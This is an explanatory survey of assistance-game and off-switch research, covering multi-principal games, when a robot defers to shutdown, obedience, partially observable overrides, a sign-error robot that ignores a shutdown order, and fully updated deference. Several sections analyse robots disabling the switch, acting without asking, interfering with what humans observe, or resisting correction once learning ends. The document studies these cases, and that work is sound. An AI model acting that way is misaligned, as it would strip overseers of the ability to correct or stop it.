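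| Pair | Kitchen worth 4, hall worth 3 | Kitchen worth 3, hall worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent controlling both players** | Both kitchen | Both hall |
| **Two best-reply players** | Both kitchen or both hall | Both kitchen or both hall |
| **Two "first movers"** | Both kitchen | Both hall |
| **Human who always goes to the hall, best-reply robot** | Both hall | Both hall |

The best-reply players have two possible outcomes where a single agent has one, so a shared payoff is not enough to make them a collective agent. The pair passes the test if both players use *first-mover rationality*, which means choosing as if the other player would see the choice and reply to it. The robot reasons that if it goes to the kitchen, the human will follow and the pair will get 4, whereas going to the hall would lead to 3. The human reasons the same way, and they meet in the kitchen.

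First movers each reason as individuals, and may even know that the other player can't see their choice. The pair therefore counts as one agent on the causal test, although neither player has a collective intention in Gold and Sugden's sense. Two team reasoners would also count as one agent on the causal test, but they would have collective intentions.

The result holds only if there is a way to break ties. If two machines are equally good, first movers may go to different ones, which a single agent would never allow.

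When θ is hidden, the single agent has to choose a pair of policies, as the coordinator does. In the drinks game, it would never choose the pair "always left" and "always coffee", but best-reply players can get stuck with that pair, so they fail the test too.

The case in the last row of the table resembles that of an assistant trained with a fixed model of human behaviour. The robot adapts to the human, but the human doesn't adapt to the payoffs, so the two don't act like one agent pursuing the best coffee. A theorem in the paper shows that if neither player responds to any change, the pair is not an agent in any interesting sense, provided the simple model keeps all the information the players act on. This applies to a robot with a stored table and a human with a fixed routine, even if they carry out the best joint plan perfectly.

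Real groups will rarely pass an exact test, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country chose a level of pollution. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels with a model that treated each country as one agent. When citizens reported their preferences and paid charges that made honesty their best option, the model's error was 95% lower than the error from assuming that the levels would not change. It was 89% lower when each country used the median vote, but 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

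A designer could test a human and a robot in the same way, by changing what the human wants and checking how well a one-agent model predicts the pair's behaviour. The predictions would probably be more accurate for a pragmatic robot paired with a human who teaches it than for a robot that cannot tell what has changed.

### Several humans with different payoffs

With only one human, the pair's goal is easy to state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending CIRL to several people with competing objectives. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues study a robot that watches several people demonstrate what they want and then maximises some combination of their payoffs. Each person tries to maximise their own payoff, so this is no longer a common-payoff game.

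Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat with a robot that controls the heating. Ana likes 20 degrees and Ben likes 24. Each person's discomfort is the square of the difference between the actual temperature and the one they like. The robot watches each of them set the thermostat when they are home alone, and then minimises their total discomfort when both are in. If each sets it to the temperature they like, the robot chooses 22 degrees, and each has a discomfort of 4. But if Ben sets it to 28 instead, the robot chooses 24. Ben's discomfort falls to 0 and Ana's rises to 16.

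In an ordinary assistance game the human has no reason to mislead the robot, because a mistaken robot lowers the human's own reward. Ben has a reason because the robot is no longer trying to maximise his payoff. If Ben identified with the household and wanted to minimise its total discomfort, an honest demonstration would again be his part in the best plan. A single human who wants their own reward already wants the team's payoff to be as large as possible, whereas several people would each first have to adopt the group's goal.

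It is therefore hard to say which team the robot belongs to:

- **The whole household.** The robot pursues the household's goal, but Ana and Ben don't, so two of the three members are missing.
- **One team with Ana and another with Ben.** These teams want different temperatures. Gold and Sugden argue that nobody can reason instrumentally as part of two units of agency at once, so the robot would need some other way to choose between them.
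- **A team of one.** The robot pursues the household's goal alone and gives its best reply to what Ana and Ben do. It should then allow for Ben's exaggeration, as any individual maximiser would.

Somebody also has to choose the household's goal. Fickinger and colleagues mention both maximising the sum of everyone's payoffs and maximising the payoff of the worst-off person. Suppose two people like 20 degrees, a third likes 26, and each person's payoff falls with the square of the distance from their preferred temperature. The first rule gives 22 degrees and the second gives 23. With one human, the two rules always give the same result.

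Changing the rule won't remove the incentive to mislead. Fickinger and colleagues adapt the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting. They assume that people care much more about what the robot does later than about their demonstrations, and that the robot does not choose at random. Under these assumptions, a rule gives every person a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it restricts the robot to two possible outcomes or lets one person decide.

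They also looked for misleading demonstrations in a small simulated grid, where the robot combined two people's demonstrations and used a standard IRL method to infer what they wanted. An honest demonstration served the second person best when the two had similar preferences, but when their preferences were very different, the second person could do better by taking a path that misrepresented their own.

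One advantage of demonstrations over votes is that people have to live with what they demonstrate. Suppose Ben spends one day alone with the thermostat for every day that the robot controls it. If he sets it to 28, he now loses 16 on the first day and 0 on the second, compared with 0 and 4 for an honest demonstration. Ben's best setting is 24.8, for a total loss of 3.2. With ten days of demonstration for every day of robot control, his best setting falls to about 24.1.

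Ben never becomes completely honest, because a very small exaggeration loses him almost no reward. If people choose from a list of separate options, even the smallest possible lie can lose them enough reward to deter them. Fickinger and colleagues prove this for a robot that acts once, choosing the option that the largest number of people like best. If everyone's favourite is worth less than 0.6 to them and beats their second choice by more than 0.1, then 13 rounds of demonstration each are enough to make honesty the best strategy, though that is a lot for one action by the robot. With three people, three options, and equal time for demonstration and robot control, making people demonstrate their choice instead of announcing it removes the opportunity to manipulate in only one ninth of cases.

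The robot may still not learn enough from honest demonstrations to choose what is best for a group. Suppose two people value tea at 0.51 and coffee at 0.49, while a third values coffee at 1 and tea at 0. Coffee is better for the group, with a total value of 1.98 against 1.02 for tea. But if everyone always takes their favourite, the robot sees only that two people choose tea and one chooses coffee. If the robot were helping just one person, knowing their favourite would be enough.

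Charges like those in the simulated countries can make people honest without changing what they care about. Suppose the robot charges Ben for the discomfort that Ben's demonstration causes Ana, and Ben minds a charge of 1 as much as a discomfort of 1. If Ben demonstrates honestly, Ben has a discomfort of 4 and a charge of 4. Setting the thermostat to 28 removes the discomfort but raises the charge to 16. With a similar charge for Ana, the heating would minimise the household's total discomfort as if a single agent were in control, although Ana and Ben would each still be reasoning only for themselves.

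## Why a robot unsure of the reward accepts being switched off

With a single human, nobody gains by misleading the robot, but the robot may still be wrong about what the human wants. The human can limit the damage by switching the robot off, if it lets them. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason not to let them because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to have this reason, since it can't achieve its goal once it is off.

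*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a robot unsure of the reward can have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

### The incentive to wait

The off-switch game is a small assistance game. The robot is considering one action, say replacing the kitchen coffee machine. Replacing it is worth U to the human, and U is negative if they would rather keep the old machine. The human knows U, while the robot knows only how likely each value is.

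The robot moves first. It can act without asking, for example by disabling the switch and going ahead, or it can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait, which leaves the human to allow the action or press the switch. Both players receive the same payoff:

| | Human would allow the action | Human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot acts** | U | U |
| **Robot waits** | U | 0 |
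| **Robot switches itself off** | 0 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected payoff from waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[payoff from waiting] − max{E[U], 0}.

Suppose the human is rational, which here means that they press the switch exactly when U is negative. Δ can then never be negative:

1. Whatever U is, waiting pays the larger of U and 0.
2. Acting pays U and switching off pays 0, so neither ever pays more than waiting.
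3. This holds for every value of U, so it also holds on average, whatever probabilities the robot gives to those values.

If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better because it avoids the losses that acting would cause and keeps the gains that switching off would give up.

For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The incentive to wait is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, the average loss that the human prevents.

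Even a confident robot has some incentive to wait. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. The incentive is then only 0.1, so even a small loss from delay, for example while the human is asleep, would outweigh it.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the first example, waiting is worth

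0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot stops deferring once e exceeds 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. The two numbers match because a good action gains as much as a bad one loses. In that case, the robot should defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is almost certain what it should do and the toddler is likely to choose badly. In the simple model, a car that is 99% sure would defer only to somebody who errs less than 1% of the time. This is reasonable if the car's confidence is justified, but a car with a wrong model could be just as confident.

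They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly this probability rises with U. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's choices depend strongly on the action's value. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. If μ is 2, σ is 10 and the human never errs, the two terms are about 3.91 and 0.84, so Δ is about 3.07. If σ is 1 instead, Δ is less than 0.01.

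Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve and let the human's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad. If the human stops a good action with probability e₁ and allows a bad one with probability e₂, waiting in the first example is worth 6 − 6e₁ − 4e₂, while acting is worth 2. The robot has no reason to bypass a human who never stops a good action, because waiting is worth at least 2 even if that human allows every bad one. It will bypass a human who stops every bad action if they also stop more than two thirds of the good ones. A robot that expects its action to be good therefore has reason to bypass the human only if the human sometimes stops good actions.

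Wängberg and colleagues conclude that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. This holds only if the human's error rate doesn't also depend on how much is at stake. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, and a good action is worth either 1 or 19 with equal probability, which keeps the average at 10. The human stops every bad action and half of the good ones. If they stop the good ones worth 1, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 19 = 5.7 and the robot should wait. If they stop the ones worth 19, waiting is worth only 0.3 and the robot should act, even though all five numbers are the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which makes deference more attractive.

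Wängberg and colleagues also model the human's mistakes by replacing the person who sometimes errs with a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for the human. The robot and this player have the same payoffs when the human would choose correctly and opposite payoffs when the human would err, so they call the off-switch game non-cooperative. The expected payoffs are the same in both models, but the difference matters if the robot can explain its plan. An unreliable teammate still wants what is good for the human and would probably make fewer mistakes after hearing the explanation, whereas an opponent could use it to do more harm.

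### Too much doubt makes the robot useless

Designers can't make a robot both safe and useful simply by making it as uncertain as possible. Suppose the robot can make any of ten drinks. The drink the human wants is worth 10, any other is worth −1, and a rejected proposal is worth 0. A hint identifies the right drink 70% of the time. If the robot follows the hint, serving that drink is worth 6.7 on average and proposing it is worth 7, so the robot's incentive to wait for the human's answer is 0.3. If it is programmed to treat the hint as worthless, it values serving a random drink at 0.1 and proposing one at 1. Its incentive to wait rises to 0.9, but nine times out of ten the human has to reject the drink and gets nothing.

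Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with customers whose preferences the robot observed imperfectly. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty increased its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more possible actions. They conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, since a robot is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

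### Deference as information

On the individual reading, the robot waits because the human's choice gives it useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a theorem about the value of information, a well-known version of which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by receiving free information before deciding. In the first example, learning whether the action is good raises the robot's expected payoff from 2 to 6.

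In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth objects that deferring to the human is different from learning what the human thinks. A robot that learns this can still choose its own action, but a robot that defers has to accept the human's choice. The difference doesn't matter if the human never errs, because the robot would then make the same choice anyway.

Neth illustrates the difference with an example adapted from Russell. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, and its average value if she does is 45. If she never errs, deferring to her is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Rob gets the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because he mishears her, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε.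 Booking without asking is then better if ε exceeds about 1.2%.

The limit is far below Rob's 10% chance of being wrong because wrongly rejecting the hotel loses 45 on average, while wrongly accepting it loses only 5. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening to Alice and then deciding is worth 40, but only because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem therefore gives Rob a reason to hear Alice's answer before he decides, but not a reason to obey it.

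Good's theorem also has conditions that a robot may not satisfy. Neth points out that a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can have reason to refuse free information, because the information might be misleading. A robot that isn't certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule can also have reason to refuse it. Exact updating is often too hard to compute, so a realistic robot should allow for some error.

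### Deference as a division of labour

On the team reading, the robot and the human look for the best plan for both of them, and the best plan gives the decision to whoever knows most about it. As with Arrow's managers, each player's rule can use only what that player knows. The table shows the average payoff of each pair of rules in the first example:

| Human's rule if the robot waits | Robot acts | Robot waits | Robot switches itself off |
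|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop only bad actions** | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| **Allow everything** | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Stop everything** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Stop only good actions** | 2 | −4 | 0 |

A team reasoner selects the only pair of strategies worth 6, in which the robot waits and the human stops the action if it is bad. This plan lets the human decide because of what they know, not because they are in charge. If the robot had private information that mattered more, the best plan might let the robot decide.

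The table also contains a trap like the one in the drinks game. If the human would stop everything, the robot's best reply is to act, and the human then gains nothing by changing their rule.

Best-reply reasoners can avoid this problem because the human chooses after hearing the robot's proposal. A rational human who knows that the action is good will allow it. The robot can foresee this, so it reaches the same plan as a team reasoner by working backwards from the human's choice. The off-switch game therefore doesn't distinguish between the two readings.

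A small change to the game does. Suppose the human has to decide whether to read about coffee machines before knowing whether the robot will ask. Reading reduces the payoff by 1 but lowers the human's error rate from 45% to 5%. Using the formula 6 − 10e, the average payoffs are:

| | Robot acts | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Human reads** | 1 | 4.5 |
| **Human doesn't read** | 2 | 1.5 |

If both reason as a team, the human reads and the robot waits. But if a best-reply robot expects the human to be unprepared, it will act, and a human who expects the robot to act has no reason to prepare. As in Hi-Lo, both outcomes are equilibria, and best-reply reasoning alone doesn't select the better one. So whether the robot defers depends partly on whether the human has prepared to supervise it.

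### A gauge in place of the human

In the original game, the robot may defer without treating the human as a teammate. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that how the robot models the human matters. If it models the human as just "an ordinary part of the environment", they say, we can replace the human with a chance event that stops the action with a fixed probability, whatever the action is worth. If this event lets the action through 60% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the first example, compared with 2 for acting, so the robot has no reason to wait.

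But this replacement makes two changes at once, because the chance event is not a player and is also unrelated to the value of the action. We can make the first change without the second. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to heat a boiler, and U is negative exactly when the pressure would become dangerous. A gauge cuts the power in those cases and no others. Leaving the gauge connected yields the larger of U and 0, just like waiting for a rational human. With the probabilities from the first example, the expected value of leaving it connected is 6, and the robot's incentive to do so is 4.

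Waiting for a gauge that errs with probability e would also be worth 6 − 10e, so the robot has more reason to defer to an accurate gauge than to a careless person. The value of waiting depends only on how likely the action is to go ahead for each value of U, not on whether a person or a device controls the switch. That the robot accepts being switched off is therefore no evidence that it treats the human as a teammate.

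One reply is that people can build a gauge for pressure but not for most of what they want, because they would first have to write down the reward function. Assistance games exist because people can't do this. On this reply, the robot needs the human only as a source of information that nothing else can provide. A better reply is that the human, unlike a gauge, can adapt to the robot. They can prepare for its questions, or stop a slightly useful action today to teach it something for tomorrow. However, the original game doesn't let the human do either.

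In the off-switch game, the human is the robot's only source of information about the reward, but this may not be true elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. Rohin Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* describes how a robot can learn from its surroundings. People have usually arranged these to suit themselves, so their state is evidence of what people want. For example, a fragile vase still standing in a busy hallway suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over.

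### Obeying orders

An off switch only lets the human veto an action, but they may also want to tell the robot what to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in every round and decides whether to follow it. The human knows θ but sometimes gives the wrong order. Unlike a robot that waits in the off-switch game, this robot makes the final decision itself, using the order as evidence about θ.

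Suppose the human either always wants coffee or always wants tea, with equal probability, and orders the wrong drink 20% of the time. After a first order for coffee, the odds are 4 to 1 that they want coffee, so the robot obeys. If the human orders coffee on the first two days and tea on the third, the odds are still 4 to 1 in favour of coffee. Serving coffee on the third day is therefore right with probability 80%, compared with 20% for obeying. In the long run, the robot serves the right drink nearly every day but follows only about 80% of the orders. A robot that always obeyed would serve the right drink only about 80% of the time.

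Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that it always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the less rational the human was, the more the robot eventually gained from disobeying, but the longer it took to learn what the human wanted. In the drinks example, if 40% of orders are wrong, the robot can eventually be right 40 percentage points more often than the orders are, but after the same first three orders it is only 60% sure that the human wants coffee.

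The best robot needs good estimates of the human's error rate and of how likely each value of θ was at the start. Milli and colleagues therefore also examine a robot that ignores those starting probabilities and acts on the value of θ that makes the orders so far most likely. This robot's choices don't change if the human errs more or less often than it assumes, as long as the human errs in the way it assumes. It also follows the first order whenever some possible value of θ would make that order the best one. They count this as an advantage, because a robot whose model omits something the human cares about will obey too little. They recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience for now, and aim in the long term for robots that judge which orders to follow.

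### Learning the reward while acting

The robot in the off-switch game expects to learn something about the reward before it finishes acting. Many designs separate learning from acting. In *reward learning*, one part of the system estimates the reward function and another then maximises the estimate. Shah and colleagues compared reward learning with assistance in 2020, and Shah explained the comparison on the podcast TalkRL.

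In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at work and can't answer questions. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. A robot in an assistance game can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants, and finish the pie. A reward-learning robot can't make this plan, because it plans as if it had finished learning.

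Combining learning with acting has two other advantages. The robot can ask only questions whose answers affect what it will do. It can also learn from Alice's behaviour and help her during the same task, for example by fetching the mixing bowl when it sees her gathering ingredients for a pie. A reward-learning robot would have to watch her make the whole pie and help the next time. Switching between separate learning and acting phases doesn't provide these advantages, because the robot can't take account in one phase of what it will do in the other. The two designs are equivalent only if all communication takes place before the robot acts.

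Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train AI assistants using people's judgements of their behaviour. They argue that RLHF can give an assistant an incentive to deceive people. Shah instead distinguishes systems by how they behave once trained, and points out that designers could use human feedback to train either kind.

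Like Fern and colleagues, Shah treats the human as part of the environment, with behaviour that depends on θ, so the advantages don't depend on the human planning with the robot. But they do assume an ideal robot that updates the probability of every possible reward function, which takes too much computation except in small problems.

The off-switch game shows how the separation can remove the reason to defer. Suppose a reward-learning robot finishes learning with the beliefs from the first example, a 60% chance of +10 and a 40% chance of −10. If its planning part assumes no further learning, it can replace these possibilities with their average, 2. It then treats the human's decision as unrelated to the action's value. If it expects the human to allow the action 60% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and acting is worth 2, so it disables the switch. This robot is as uncertain as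 the one that waits, but it doesn't expect to learn anything from the human's choice.

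## When the best joint policy overrides the human

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure of the reward has reason to wait for a rational human, who knows everything the robot knows and also knows what the action is worth. But real assistants often have information their users lack. A coding assistant, for example, may have read files its user has never opened. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give each player some private information and find that the best joint policy sometimes has the assistant act without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

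### The file-deletion game

A human wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a program for the job that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. Legacy code works on version 1.0 and modern code works on version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs for both players, and not running it is worth 0:

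| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code fails on the newer system without crashing it. The assistant can run the code immediately, switch itself off, or ask the human and accept the answer.

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the question. On version 1.0, allowing the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, allowing it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the human allows it. The pair earns (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average, which is the most it can earn when the assistant always asks.

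Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human gives the same answers as before, but the average payoff rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well.

Asking about legacy code is a mistake because the human would give the wrong answer on both systems. They would refuse on version 1.0, where the code works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking is therefore worth (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2, while running the code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The human's answers are still rational, because they can't see the code and modern code has larger potential losses and gains, so their answers are chosen with it in mind.

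Garber and colleagues describe waiting as an implicit message. A human who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the question that the code is modern. In this game the message doesn't change the human's answers, so the assistant would have the same reason to run legacy code even if the human inferred nothing from the question.

If the assistant's information adds nothing to the human's, there is a best joint policy in which the assistant always asks, as in the original off-switch game, and if the human's information adds nothing to the assistant's, there is one in which it never asks. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the human knows only the first digit. If the human knows the full version number, the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without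 asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. This is because knowing the full number leads the human to allow code on version 1.1, which is right for one kind of code and wrong for the other.

### The human's place in the best plan

The two plans for deleting files differ in only one of the four cases, when the human has version 1.0 and the assistant has legacy code. In that case, the plan that always asks yields 0 and the plan with the override yields 3. The override never leaves the human worse off, so a human choosing beforehand would pick the plan that includes it. This is a good defence of the assistant, provided its model is correct and the payoffs include everything the human cares about.

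It also shows that being on a team with the robot gives the human no priority. In the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking, so an assistant that asked would not be doing its part.

On the individual reading, the assistant makes the same override if it expects the human to refuse on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0. But players who each choose a best reply to the other can also get stuck in a worse equilibrium, where the assistant asks about legacy code and switches itself off when it has modern code, while the human allows on version 1.0 and refuses on version 2.0. The shared payoff is then only 3/4. Team reasoning avoids this equilibrium and so earns more, but in this case it also makes the assistant less deferential, because in the worse equilibrium the assistant never runs anything without permission.

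The human may object to not being asked. Suppose they lose d whenever the assistant runs code without permission. The plan with the override is then worth 7/4 − d/2, so always asking is better when d exceeds 3/2. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may leave out part of what people want, and that an assistant which avoids shutdown to maximise it may then be concerning. But even if designers include d, on both readings the human's authority is just one more item in the payoff, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh.

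A shared payoff can also give the assistant a reason to affect what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best assistant must sometimes interfere with the human's observations, even when the human plays optimally. Garber and colleagues find a similar incentive when the human infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asks. In their example, the pair earns 1/3 on average when this human has detailed information and 1/2 when they have less. With the detailed information, the human refuses when the action looks slightly bad on average, even if the assistant can see that it is good. If the human took account of when the assistant asks, the pair could earn 1/2 with the detailed information too. The team reading does better here because it changes the human's policy as well as the assistant's.

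### Letting the players talk

Sharing the private information that causes the override can prevent it, but can also let the assistant take over every decision. Suppose the assistant can first tell the human whether the code is legacy or modern. It can then always ask, and the human will allow the code exactly when it works, which earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If instead the human can tell the assistant which version they have, the assistant can make every decision alone, which also earns 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either player can report everything they have observed, there is a best pair of policies in which the other makes all the decisions.

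The payoff alone gives a designer no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other. A designer who wants the human to decide should let the assistant report to the human, but the reason for wanting this must be something other than the shared reward.

Partial reports can make matters worse. Extra messages never lower the best possible payoff, since the players can ignore them, but they can reduce deference. Suppose the assistant sees one of three kinds of code and the human sees which of four computers they have, with all twelve combinations equally likely. This example follows one by Garber and colleagues, with different payoffs for code Z because their numbers produce a tie:

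| | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer 1** | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| **Computer 2** | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| **Computer 3** | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| **Computer 4** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

1. If the assistant can't send messages, the best plan is always to ask. The human allows the code only on computer 4, for an average of 30/12 = 2.5. Running Z without asking would lower this to 29/12.
2. If the assistant can choose between two messages, it does best to use them to distinguish X from Y, and to run Z without asking. This earns 39/12 = 3.25. If it always asked, two kinds of code would have to share a message, and the pair could earn at most 38/12.
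3. With three messages it can name every kind of code. It then always asks, and the pair earns 43/12, about 3.6.

Deference therefore falls and then rises again as the assistant becomes able to say more. Restricting the human's messages doesn't reliably increase deference either. In another example from the same paper, letting the human send one yes-or-no message raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.3 and makes the assistant ask in more cases.

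The players also need to agree on what the messages mean, and team reasoning helps with this only as far as it did in the drinks game.

### A sign error in the reward function

The assistant in the file-deletion game overrides the human because its model is correct, but a robot may also override the human because its model is mistaken. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes four kinds of scenario in which a robot that learns the human's reward fails to behave corrigibly. In the simplest, a single sign error makes the robot ignore an order to shut down.

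The robot first chooses between a safe action, worth 1, and a risky one. If it starts the risky action, the human can order a shutdown, which is worth 0. Finishing the risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and recommends an action at each point. The robot treats the recommendation as evidence about θ, assumes the human makes a mistake less than 1% of the time, and then decides for itself.

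There is a 10% chance that the programmers have typed a plus sign in place of the minus, so that the robot maximises 2 + 52θ:

| Outcome | Correct value | Value to the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe action** | 1 | 1 |
| **Shutdown** | 0 | 0 |
| **Finish risky action, θ = 0** | 2 | 2 |
| **Finish risky action, θ = 1** | −50 | 54 |

Suppose θ is 1. The human recommends the safe action, but the faulty robot starts the risky one. The human then orders it to shut down, but it continues and causes a loss of 50. The robot is uncertain about θ in the way the designers intended, but finishing looks better to it than shutting down for both values of θ, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its decision. It can only interpret the shutdown order as a slip, because in its model a rational human would never give one.

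The faulty robot meets a human with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which subtracts 2.5 from the average payoff. Even with the best possible outcomes in the other 95%, the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05, so no human policy can make it positive.

The proof that a robot should defer doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about θ and the right reward function. Designers might look for errors by having the robot obey for a trial period and checking whether its model predicts the human's orders. This could reveal a wrong sign, since the robot would keep mispredicting the orders. But Carey points out that the check relies on other parts of the same model. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It will predict the human perfectly and may then do the bad action forever, which means never shutting down if shutting down was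 the good action.

Neither reading of the robot helps here. A team-reasoning robot that has the sign of the reward wrong would work out the best joint plan for that wrong reward, in which the human's part is to recommend the risky action. On Sugden's account, a team member should stop and reconsider when others seem not to share the objective. But this robot is certain that the human shares its objective, so it cannot conclude otherwise.

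One reply is that every method fails under some error, and Carey's other scenarios support this. Even a robot hard-coded to obey shutdown orders may take a route on which the human can't give one. But some methods need fewer things to be right than others. Carey wants shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can check thoroughly, instead of on the whole reward function, the prior and the robot's classification of actions.

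### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot without bugs also loses its reason to defer once it has learned what it can from the human. This is the *problem of fully updated deference*. The entry of that name in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with a robot that considers three possible reward functions.

Suppose the robot has started to act on the first function when it sees people running for the off switch. It concludes that the first function is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. It expects to achieve 10 if it maximises the right function and 0 if it maximises the wrong one. With some illustrative numbers for the remaining options, it compares:

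| Option | Average value by the robot's estimate |
|---|---|
| **Maximise one of the two remaining functions** | 5 |
| **Find a compromise between the two** | 6 |
| **Shut down and leave things to people** | 7 |
| **Stay on, find out which function is right, then maximise it** | 9 |

If the robot had only the first three options, it would shut down. It thinks people are less capable than it is, but they know which function is right, and that knowledge is worth more than its extra ability. The last option removes the people's advantage, because the robot can investigate, at a loss of 1, and then combine their knowledge with its own ability.

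A robot that expects to learn the right reward function from people later has a reason to prevent a shutdown now. Designers could try to make it believe that it can't learn from people, but this would also remove its reason to defer. The robot defers because it expects people to do well without it, and it expects this only because it believes that their behaviour reflects the right reward function. If their behaviour does reflect that function, the robot can learn from it.

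Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an exact formula for how learning reduces deference in a game with one decision. The robot's belief is again a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/τ)), where a larger τ means more mistakes. The robot defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2τ).

Suppose μ is 2 and τ is 1. Each time the uncertainty σ halves, the right-hand side falls to a quarter of its value. If σ is 4, the right-hand side is 8 and the robot defers. If learning reduces σ to 2, the right-hand side equals μ and the robot is indifferent. If σ falls to 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the robot acts without asking.

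*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the problem. Russell objects that the robot in the argument becomes certain of a very bad reward function, which could happen only if its designers initially gave the true one zero probability. He adds that a slightly wrong function that gave people 99.9% of what the right one would give them would probably still leave them much better off than their own efforts would. Russell also points out that staying on to observe is itself an action, so if it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the original argument gives the robot a reason to ask first.

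Yudkowsky answers that the robot stops learning when it expects further evidence not to be worth gathering, rather than when it becomes certain, and that it can foresee this from the beginning. He expects any learning rule that people can currently write to end far from what they want, and the robot would then resist correction. A robot with a perfect rule wouldn't need correction, but it still wouldn't let anyone correct it.

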